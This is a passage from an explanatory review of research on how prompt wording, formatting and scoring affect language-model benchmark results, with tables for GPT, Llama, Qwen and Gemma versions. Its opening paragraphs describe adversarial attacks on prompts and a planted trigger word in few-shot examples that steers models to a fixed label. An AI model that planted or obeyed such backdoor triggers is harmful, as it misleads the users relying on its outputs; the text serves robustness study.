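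Under that warning, GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted list on 9.8% of altered items, compared with 2.6% of originals. It often replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. The increase in off-list answers could account for up to half of its 14.4-point drop with that prompt. When GPT-4 gave an off-list answer, it usually called the sentiment "neutral". Both kinds of answer count as errors, though they may be the most sensible replies to a garbled sentence.

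The same researchers varied the style of the test items and of the examples. GPT-4 did consistently better than GPT-3.5 on text in styles such as Shakespearean English, and when the examples differed in style from the item. Examples from another subject area helped GPT-4 when that area was close to the item's and hurt it when the area was distant. They lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy in every case. Yuan and colleagues had found that examples from another subject area gave gpt-3.5-turbo a small average gain, so the effect seems to depend on the datasets.

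GPT-4 was less easily misled than GPT-3.5 by examples in the prompt in which an accidental pattern predicted the label. But it was more easily misled when researchers planted a trigger, a meaningless word that always came with the same label in the examples. Both models tended to give that label whenever the trigger appeared in the test item, especially if the planted examples were close to that item. GPT-4 may have done this more because it is better at picking up patterns from its prompt.

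### One set of altered prompts for 33 versions

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes benchmarks like *DecodingTrust* as snapshots in time. In *Robustness Over Time*, first posted in 2023, Liu and colleagues tried to follow models from version to version. They have since extended it to ten GPT, thirteen Llama and ten Qwen versions. The newest are the Qwen3 models of 2025, so the study doesn't cover models released in 2026.

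Liu and colleagues gave every version the same altered text. The altered instructions come from PromptBench, which was built by applying seven kinds of attack to instructions using older models such as T5. Some attacks add typos or random strings, some swap in synonyms, and some imitate the phrasing of non-native English speakers. The altered items come from AdvGLUE and the clean ones from GLUE, and both cover five tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, RTE and QNLI).

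The few-shot prompts contain three examples. Liu and colleagues altered the instruction, the examples and the test item, separately and in every combination, and reported each condition's relative drop in performance from the unaltered prompt. They ran every task three times, with the temperature set to 0 for the GPT models and 0.6 for Llama and Qwen.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The table gives each GPT version's average relative drop in percent, calculated from the published figures. A negative number means the model did better with the altered text.

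| Version | Zero-shot: instruction altered | Zero-shot: item altered | Zero-shot: both | Three-shot: instruction altered | Three-shot: examples altered | Three-shot: item altered | Three-shot: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 2.8 | −1.1 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 44.1 | 20.7 | 55.5 | 20.6 | −18.8 | 22.5 | 35.3 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 27.5 | 4.4 | −1.3 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
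| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 6.7 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
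| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 11.3 | 13.1 |

These averages exclude RTE, where the results look like an artefact. With examples in the prompt and an altered item, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions lost exactly 19.7% in 23 of 28 cases. In most of them, altering only the instruction or the examples changed nothing. The simplest explanation is that the models gave nearly every RTE item the same label.

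Examples made the GPT models much less sensitive to an altered instruction. The June version of GPT-3.5 lost 16.7% zero-shot but only 2.8% with three examples, consistent with Gu and colleagues' results for an instruction-tuned T5. Examples helped much less against altered items. With examples in the prompt, altering the item did the most harm for all ten versions. Zero-shot, altering the instruction hurt all three GPT-3.5 versions at least as much as altering the item, while altering the item was clearly worse for GPT-4o and most versions of GPT-4.

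Altered examples usually did little harm. The main exceptions were the January and April 2024 versions of GPT-4, whose performance on QNLI fell by 21% and 22%.

The first GPT-4 did clearly better than GPT-3.5, but later GPT-4 versions mostly did worse than the first. The April 2024 version also lost accuracy on clean prompts, scoring 68.5% on MNLI with three examples, compared with 83.7% to 87.1% for the three earlier versions. GPT-4o handled altered instructions about as well as the first GPT-4 but lost more accuracy on altered items. Its three versions hardly differ.

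The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 stands out, probably because it had trouble with the form of the answer rather than because altered text confused it more. Its zero-shot accuracy on clean SST-2 items was 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often didn't follow the response template. Its relative drop of 44% from such a low starting point mostly reflects this problem, as does its 18.8% gain from altered examples, nearly all of which comes from QQP.

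### Llama and Qwen

Many of the Llama and Qwen results are doubtful. On SST-2, all 23 Llama and Qwen versions did better zero-shot on the altered sentences than on the clean ones, by 9% to 55%, while every GPT version did worse. Typing errors and misleading synonyms seem unlikely to help these models judge film reviews.

On RTE, eleven of the thirteen Llama versions gained exactly 24.6% with three examples and an altered item, regardless of size. Both this gain and GPT's 19.7% loss would result if the models always gave one label, with GPT and Llama choosing opposite ones. The figures fit if GPT's label is correct for about 55.5% of the clean items and 44.6% of the altered ones. But if every altered item had a clean partner with the same answer, always giving one label would score the same on both sets. The two sets are therefore probably not matched, and some of the drop on other tasks,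 including GPT's, may come from comparing different items.

The scoring adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues raised the probability of the label words and let the models produce only one token, but Llama's tokenizer splits "not_entailment", a label in both RTE and QNLI, into five. They note that Llama models sometimes got the meaning right on QNLI without matching the label. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was 7.3 times as accurate on QNLI with everything altered as with a clean three-shot prompt. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its clean score was at most 13.6%. For Qwen2 with 7 billion weights, they report zero-shot scores of 5.3% on QNLI and 1.9% on RTE.

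MNLI looks less distorted. These are the relative drops in percent on that task.

| Version | Zero-shot: instruction altered | Zero-shot: item altered | Three-shot: instruction altered | Three-shot: examples altered | Three-shot: item altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 10.8 | 7.0 | −2.7 | −20.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.1 | 23.2 | −7.3 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | −27.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −7.3 | 1.3 |
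| Llama 3, 70 billion | −5.2 | −3.9 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 instruct, 70 billion | −28.7 | 9.7 | −2.8 | −5.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | −1.6 | 5.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | −6.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −8.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | −2.5 | 7.1 | 0.1 | −8.3 | 3.3 |

There is no steady trend across generations. Among the large base models, zero-shot losses on altered items rose from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and disappeared in Llama 3. Among the small ones, Llama 3 did worst, losing 18.6%, compared with 7.2% for Llama 1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though the difference was tiny when the prompt included examples.

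Altering the item hurt these Qwen versions more than any other change to MNLI prompts. The Llama versions showed no such consistency. Llama 2 70B Chat had the worst losses from altered examples, 43.7% on SST-2 and 33.6% on QQP. It lost less on both tasks when the items were altered.

Liu and colleagues draw stronger conclusions, saying that the upgraded 32-billion-parameter Qwen models were worse than their predecessors in 11 of 15 zero-shot comparisons. In the published figures, Qwen3 was worse than Qwen2.5 in 10, and in four of those it still did better on altered text than on clean text, but by a smaller margin than Qwen2.5. They also call Qwen especially vulnerable to altered items because accuracy fell in 29 of 50 few-shot cases. Where only the item changed, the published figures show a drop in just 23 of 50. Their broader claim, that newer versions and larger models are not reliably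 more robust, is better supported because it requires only that no consistent improvement appears.

They suggest that training for safety may explain some of the losses. To test this, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on about 20,000 safety examples. Its zero-shot score fell from 83.8% to 52.2% on SST-2 and from 57.7% to 38.3% on MNLI, but rose on RTE and QNLI, where it had been close to zero. So training for one purpose can disrupt classification. But most of the new scores are near or below what guessing would give, so the model may have become worse at producing the labels rather than at understanding the text. The experiment also can't show what OpenAI changed between its own versions.

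### A model that changed under the same name

A program that calls "gpt-3.5-turbo" gets whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to that name. To see how this affects users, Liu and colleagues repeated their classification tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from 22 January 2024.

GPT-3.5's results changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February. Zero-shot accuracy fell noticeably on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI, with and without altered text, and rose on QQP. This was because OpenAI had switched the name "GPT-3.5" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February, according to its release notes. Someone using GPT-3.5 to classify reviews could have lost accuracy that week without changing their prompt.

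With three examples in the prompt, the switch had much less effect. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on every task except QQP, where it rose. The examples may make up for changes in how a new version responds to an instruction alone.

Liu and colleagues suspect that minor, unannounced updates by OpenAI caused the small fluctuations after the switch, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain them. GPT-4 hardly changed during the tests. The name "gpt-4" pointed to the June 2023 version, so this stability shows only that OpenAI changed that version little, if at all.

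### Old attacks and familiar test items

*Robustness Over Time* relies on attacks made with older models. Liu and colleagues reused them because making new ones would have required many more paid queries. AdvGLUE++ suggests that such attacks underestimate how badly newer models can fail. Yet later GPT-4 versions lost more performance under these attacks than the first version did, a result that is harder to dismiss because the attacks should have been getting easier for newer models.

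Test items that models saw in training are a less predictable problem. GLUE's clean items have been online longer than AdvGLUE's altered ones. If a model has memorised only the clean items, its drop in score on the altered ones will be too large. If it has memorised both, the drop will be too small. Each new version may have seen a different mix, so comparisons between versions are also unreliable.

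Liu and colleagues think much overlap between the test and training data is unlikely, but say they can't check because OpenAI and Meta haven't released their training data. *DecodingTrust* is somewhat better protected against such overlap because it used AdvGLUE's test items, which weren't public, while Wang, Hu and colleagues had to use the public development set.

### The same prompt in four layouts

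None of these objections applies to tests that change only the prompt's format. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) wrote the same prompts as plain text, as Markdown with headings, and in YAML and JSON, two formats for structured data. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two of their tasks are close to language understanding: listing the named entities in 500 passages from financial documents, with one solved example in the prompt, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

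| Layout | Entities: GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Entities: GPT-4, June 2023 | Entities: GPT-4, November 2023 | MMLU: GPT-3.5, June 2023 | MMLU: GPT-4, June 2023 | MMLU: GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 37.2 | 47.2 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Markdown | 28.0 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| YAML | 24.6 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| JSON | 28.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 |
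| Spread | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |

The second GPT-3.5 version, which accepts longer prompts, gave similar results. GPT-4 was less sensitive to layout than GPT-3.5 on both tasks. The November version of GPT-4 was more robust than the June version on named entities but not on MMLU, where its spread was twice as large because it did much worse with JSON. He and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the November version is more robust.

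The prompts for the entity task differed in content as well as layout. Three of them include a short sample of the answer format and an instruction for passages without entities, but the YAML prompt has neither. GPT-3.5 did worst with YAML, so the missing text may account for some of the spread in its scores. GPT-4 did best with YAML, so it apparently didn't need that text.

He and colleagues also compared individual responses on MMLU. GPT-3.5 gave identical responses under Markdown and JSON for only 16% of questions, while GPT-4's figure was above 50% for every pair of layouts. The 16% is suspiciously low, because two layouts that score 50.0% and 59.7% would both be right on about 30% of questions even if their results were unrelated. The measure may therefore count differences in how a response was written as well as in which option the model chose.

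The best prompt layout for one model can be the worst for its successor. Plain text was the best layout for GPT-3.5 on named entities and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. On MMLU, JSON was the best for GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4. The gap between the models therefore depended on the layout. The November GPT-4 scored 14 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU when both used JSON, and 31 points higher when both used Markdown.

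## Scores over many prompts instead of one, from 2023

GPT-3.5's MMLU score varied by almost ten points across four prompt layouts. Prompt writers also make many smaller choices, such as whether to write "Answer:" or "ANSWER -" and whether to label the options A and B or I and II. Each combination of these choices is a different template. Since 2023, several groups have treated templates as a sample from a large population, as test designers do with questions, and have reported the range of scores over tens or hundreds of templates.

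### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that estimates a model's best and worst score on a task when only the prompt's formatting changes. It defines the possible formats with a grammar, a set of rules for combining small parts. The basic part is a field, which has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for the text. A line break or a mark such as " || " joins the fields. For tasks with options, the grammar also covers the numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it.

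Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. "Passage: … || Answer: …" can therefore become "PASSAGE - … || ANSWER - …", but "Passage" can't become "Text". Other rules exclude unnatural combinations. Any examples in the prompt use the same format as the test item.

Testing hundreds of formats on every item would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses a search method called Thompson sampling:

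1. It draws a set of formats at random and gives each a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based at first on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. It draws one value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest value.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new items and updates the distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half its budget, then searches for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest value each time.

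The method tests promising formats most often, but it also tests formats with few results so far because the distribution of their possible scores is still wide. For a task with 2,500 items and 320 formats, testing 5% of the 800,000 combinations gave an estimate within two points of the true **spread**, the best format's score minus the worst's.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the prompt format, keeping the examples and their order fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples, and the largest gap for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. On a task of deciding whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion, Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. These scores come from ranking the probabilities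 of the possible labels. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the model's written answers, the result reversed, with 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without, so part of the effect depends on the scoring method.

Adding examples or using a larger model did not remove the problem. With 320 formats and one example, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. With five examples, the maximum was still 84.1, and a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 31 points. The median was higher than for the smaller models, but this doesn't show that the 70B model is more sensitive, because testing 320 formats instead of ten gives far more chances of an extreme score. All of these prompts contained at least one example, so the experiment doesn't compare few-shot with zero-shot prompting.

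GPT-3.5 did better, with a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. This result is more impressive than it looks because Sclar and colleagues scored the model's written answers. Scored the same way, the smaller open models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points with only ten formats. But GPT-3.5's spread still reached 56 points on one task.

A prompt format that works well for one model is only slightly more likely than chance to work well for another. When one format beat another with Llama 2 7B, it also did so with the 13B version 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format can therefore change which model scores higher. If either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

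### Paraphrases and rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewording the instructions, which FormatSpread does not do, changes the ranking of models. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand. This left about 240 valid instructions per task from LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 per task from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They added 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks with instructions that Sun and colleagues had collected. Altogether they tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and item.

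Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every instruction ranks the models identically and approaches 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the T0++ model ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Agreement may have been higher on BIG-bench Hard partly because they added an example of the answer format to every instruction there.

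Some of the disagreement must be noise. Each instruction was tested on only 100 items, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five points, enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores. Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of instructions whose model rankings mostly disagreed. But 240 instructions form 28,680 pairs, and the most extreme of so many pairs is weak evidence about a typical one. More convincingly, a separate test found statistically significant differences in performance between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks.

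Changing a single word in a prompt could change accuracy a great deal. Falcon 7B scored 81% when asked for a word that does not "contain" a given letter, but 19% when the instruction used "have" instead. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to sentiment or inference tasks, which differ from letter puzzles.

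The instructions that come with a benchmark may also inflate scores. Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on LMENTRY, and in 72.5% of cases the model scored higher with the original instruction than its estimated average over the paraphrases. The advantage averaged 21 points for davinci.

They recommend choosing the measure by its purpose. A company that will build one fixed template into its product needs the score of the best template, checked on new items so that it doesn't reward luck. A developer who wants to describe a model in general should report the average. For a product in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

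combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B's best score was 0.74 but its average across instructions was 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 under every instruction would have a combined score of 0.50.

DOVE, a benchmark from 2025, varies several parts of the prompt together. According to Sadrieh, these include delimiters, option labels, instruction wording and examples, and models are brittle to these combined changes too. Varying the parts together matters because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Sclar and colleagues found evidence of this when they changed one detail of a format and then a second. Accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is the share expected if the three scores were in random order. Testing each part separately could therefore miss the worst combinations,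 and improving a prompt one small change at a time may not lead to the best prompt.

### Measures over templates and measures over items

Spread depends on just two templates, the best and the worst. The standard deviation uses all of them:

standard deviation = √(average of (*A*<sub>t</sub> − *m*)²)

where *A*<sub>t</sub> is the score under template *t* and *m* is the average score. The worst-case score is usually the lowest *A*<sub>t</sub>. All three start from the total score of each template, so they can miss changes that cancel out.

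Per-item consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer under every template. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced a related measure, **PromptSensiScore**. For each item, it compares every pair of prompts and counts the pairs in which the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If the model is right under *k* of *n* prompts, the item's score is

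*S* = *k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

and PromptSensiScore is the average of *S* over all items. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs, so an item that the model gets right nine times has a score of 27/66, or 0.41.

Models A and B from the earlier example both score 80 out of 100 under each of two templates, but only A gets the same 80 items right both times. A third model, C, scores 80 under the first template and 70 under the second, and all 70 items it gets right under the second are among the 80 it gets right under the first.

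| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, first template | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score, second template | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Spread | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Score under the worst template | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Items right under both templates | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Per-item consistency | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| PromptSensiScore | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Measured by spread, B is as robust as A and more robust than C. Yet 40 of B's items change between right and wrong, compared with ten of C's. B's worst-case score is 80 if it means the score on its worst template, but 60 if an item counts only when B gets it right under both templates.

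Sadrieh uses the same contrast to calculate how much of the variation depends on the item:

interaction share = 1 − (spread over whole templates / average gap between best and worst result on each item)

The usual spread misses 100% of the gap on individual items for B, whose templates are equally good overall, and 0% for C, whose second template is never better on any item. Sadrieh's average is 54%.

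Item-level measures count a model as stable on items it always gets wrong. To correct for this, Sadrieh also reports the variation on only those items that the model gets right under at least one template. PromptSensiScore has no such correction, and it also depends on accuracy. With 12 prompts and an average accuracy of *a*, it can't exceed 2*a*(1 − *a*) × 12/11. This limit is 0.52 at 60% accuracy but 0.08 at 96%. Zhuo and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as high robustness, so a model with 96% accuracy always counts as highly robust.

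They tested eight open models with 12 handwritten prompts on two datasets of multiple-choice questions, one of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks. More accurate models tended to have lower sensitivity on all but the mathematics set, though the limit above would by itself produce part of this pattern.

In a more informative experiment, they gave four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 110 billion weights, between zero and seven examples on the two multiple-choice datasets. Sensitivity fell for every model as examples were added, and the first example made the most difference. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose little, so the lower sensitivity wasn't just a side effect of more correct answers. Liu and colleagues similarly found that altered instructions hurt GPT models less when the prompt included three examples. The Qwen1.5 results don't contradict those of Sclar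 and colleagues, who compared one example with five and never tested zero-shot.

### Repairs compared on 52 tasks

Several methods are claimed to reduce prompt sensitivity, but their inventors tested them on different models and tasks. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 52 tasks chosen by the criteria of Sclar and colleagues, using eight Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion weights (Gemma is Google's open model family). The baseline was a prompt with two examples, and the paper measured the spread over ten formats.

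| Method | How it works | Accuracy compared with the baseline | Models with a significantly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log probability over a batch of items | Higher for all eight models | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages the label probabilities over several formats | Lower | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights on labelled items in several formats | Much higher | 1 of 8, with a larger spread on another |

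Batch calibration reduced spread the most, and it needs no labels and almost no extra computing. Template ensembles did worse when one format was especially bad, because its probabilities pulled down the average. Fine-tuning made the models better at the tasks but hardly less sensitive to formatting. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to different formats made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning alone. Another method, which penalises answers that change when random tokens in the input change, ranked last of the five main methods for answer quality.

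These rankings depend on the test data. Batch calibration assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. If 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, the model should give "positive" a high average probability, and subtracting that average removes correct information. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by giving the most common label 90% of the items in every task. They ranked the methods by Matthews correlation, a score that doesn't reward a model for always choosing the most common label. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the plain few-shot prompt's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. The contextual calibration of Zhao and colleagues estimates the bias from an empty input, so an unbalanced batch wouldn't affect that estimate.

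Fine-tuning kept the best average rank, 1.7, under both conditions, but its accuracy fell below that of the few-shot prompt when the training items came from a different dataset. New combinations of familiar format parts made little difference, though Seleznyov and colleagues point out that fine-tuning had offered little protection against format changes to begin with.

They also tested GPT-4.1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on ten of the tasks. Users can't always see the probabilities of such models, so they tested only one repair, a vote. The model answers each item under several formats, and the most common answer counts.

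| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Spread | Spread with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 | |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 was only about two points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but its spread was a sixth as large, so accuracy alone can't explain its stability. But on some tasks the spread of the two large models reached 8 to 10 points. Voting across formats reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases without lowering average accuracy, although each extra format requires another request to the model.

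### Does a larger model help?

Seleznyov and colleagues take the results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 as a sign that scale improves robustness. But these models were also trained differently from the small ones, so comparing sizes within a model family is a better test. The same paper gives standard deviations across prompt formats for all 52 tasks, under two scoring methods.

| Model | Ranking the label probabilities | Checking the written answer |
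|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 3 | 14 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1.5 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2 | 7 |

The largest model in each family was the most stable under probability ranking, but size didn't help at all when the models wrote out their answers. Larger models may well rank labels more consistently without being any more consistent in how they write out answers.

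ProSA's results on model size are also mixed. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive of the eight models, but the next two had only 7 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights were about equally sensitive. The paper's abstract still says that larger models are more robust. Size helped most clearly when the prompt included several examples, which seem to have helped the larger Qwen models more.

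Papers on prompt sensitivity often cite *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that scale doesn't help. Cao and colleagues took a set of open-ended requests, such as writing a story about a character, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. GPT-4 compared each response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's response was better, with 50% meaning equal quality. Cao and colleagues took the best and worst scores among the 11 versions of each request, the original and ten paraphrases, then averaged each over all requests. The last column below is the standard deviation divided by the average.

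| Model | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 | 0.53 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling improves average performance but not robustness, because the standard deviation rose from 13.3 to 15.6. However, the 7B model's scores were so low that they could not fall much further. The 70B model's scores varied least relative to their average, and its worst score was the highest of the three models'.

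The 70B model's 45-point gap between best and worst also can't be compared with a FormatSpread figure, because it is a per-item gap, like the 40-point gap between B's best and worst results when its spread is zero. It also depends on a judge's opinion of free text, so some of it may be noise in the judging. The result is weak evidence about tasks with one correct answer.

For those tasks, the evidence suggests that increasing model size within a family improves robustness modestly and unevenly at most. GPT-3.5 and the two large models of 2025 were clearly less sensitive to formatting than small open models, but nobody has separated the effects of their size and training.

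### How many templates are enough

The number of templates needed depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For the average score, the standard error from the choice of templates is the standard deviation across templates divided by the square root of the number of templates. Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 30 tasks with Llama 2 7B and found a median standard deviation of about four points. At that level, ten random templates would give a standard error of 1.3 points, and 16 would give one point. GPT-4.1, with a standard deviation of one point, would need one template for the same precision. Gemma 2 9B, with a standard deviation of 16 points for written answers, would need about 250.

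Cao and colleagues report that ten paraphrases were enough to capture the variability in their test. Ten may be a reasonable minimum for estimating an average or a standard deviation, but not the best or worst score, because each added template can set a new extreme. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise the spread, the gap between the best and worst scores, by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points, the expected spread would be about 12 points with 10 templates, 15 with 20 and 23 with 320. Two spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of templates, drawn in the same way.

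Adding templates also doesn't make up for having too few test items. With 100 items per template, chance alone can separate two equally good templates by several points, and the best and worst of a large set will look further apart than they are. Testing every template on the same items removes some of this noise, and using 1,000 items instead of 100 cuts the rest by about two thirds. Mizrahi and colleagues found that leaving in the 10% to 16% of paraphrases that were faulty hardly changed how models ranked on best, average or combined scores, so testers can spend less effort checking paraphrases by hand.

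## How much measured prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring, 2025 and 2026

All the measures of prompt sensitivity start from answers that a program has marked right or wrong. A new template can lower the score just by leading the model to put a correct answer in words the program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity arises this way, and that the models are steadier than their scores.

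### Two ways to mark a correct answer wrong

A model given the earlier review, "A warm, funny film that never drags", might reply "The review is favourable." Any human reader would accept that answer, but a scorer that looks for the string "positive" marks it wrong. If a second template leads the model to reply "Positive", the tester records a gain in accuracy, even though the model judged the review the same way both times.

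Other scoring methods take whichever label word is more likely to come next as the model's answer, without using a written reply. The probabilities below are invented.

| End of the prompt | "Positive" | "Negative" | All other words | Scorer's answer | What the model would write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive or negative? Answer:" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Positive | "Positive" |
| "Positive or negative? Reply in a sentence." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Negative | "The review is favourable." |

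With the second prompt, the model would almost certainly begin with "The", which the scoring ignores. The scored answer depends on a difference of one percentage point between the probabilities of two words that the model was very unlikely to write.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had described a related problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" share the probability of a single meaning, so a correct option can score lower than a wrong one that has no synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't change the result if the total probability of words outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The first prompt in the table meets this condition (0.10 against a gap of 0.70), and the second doesn't (0.97 against 0.01).

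The two kinds of scoring often give different results. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to four instruction-tuned models and told them to reply with a single letter. They trained a classifier to identify the answer in each written reply. The most probable letter differed from the written answer on 10% of questions for Mistral 7B and on 57% for Gemma 7B. Gemma scored 30.2% by probability and 50.8% by its written answers.

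When a rule extracts the answer from a model's written reply, the choice of rule can also change the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for typical phrases and equals signs.

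A scoring rule can make a prompt seem to affect accuracy when it doesn't. In a synthetic run for *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), 154 of 400 replies were marked correct without a hint, and none of 400 with a wrong hint. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The hint had only changed how often the model added the marker. After the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 replies were marked correct.

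### Hua and colleagues' test

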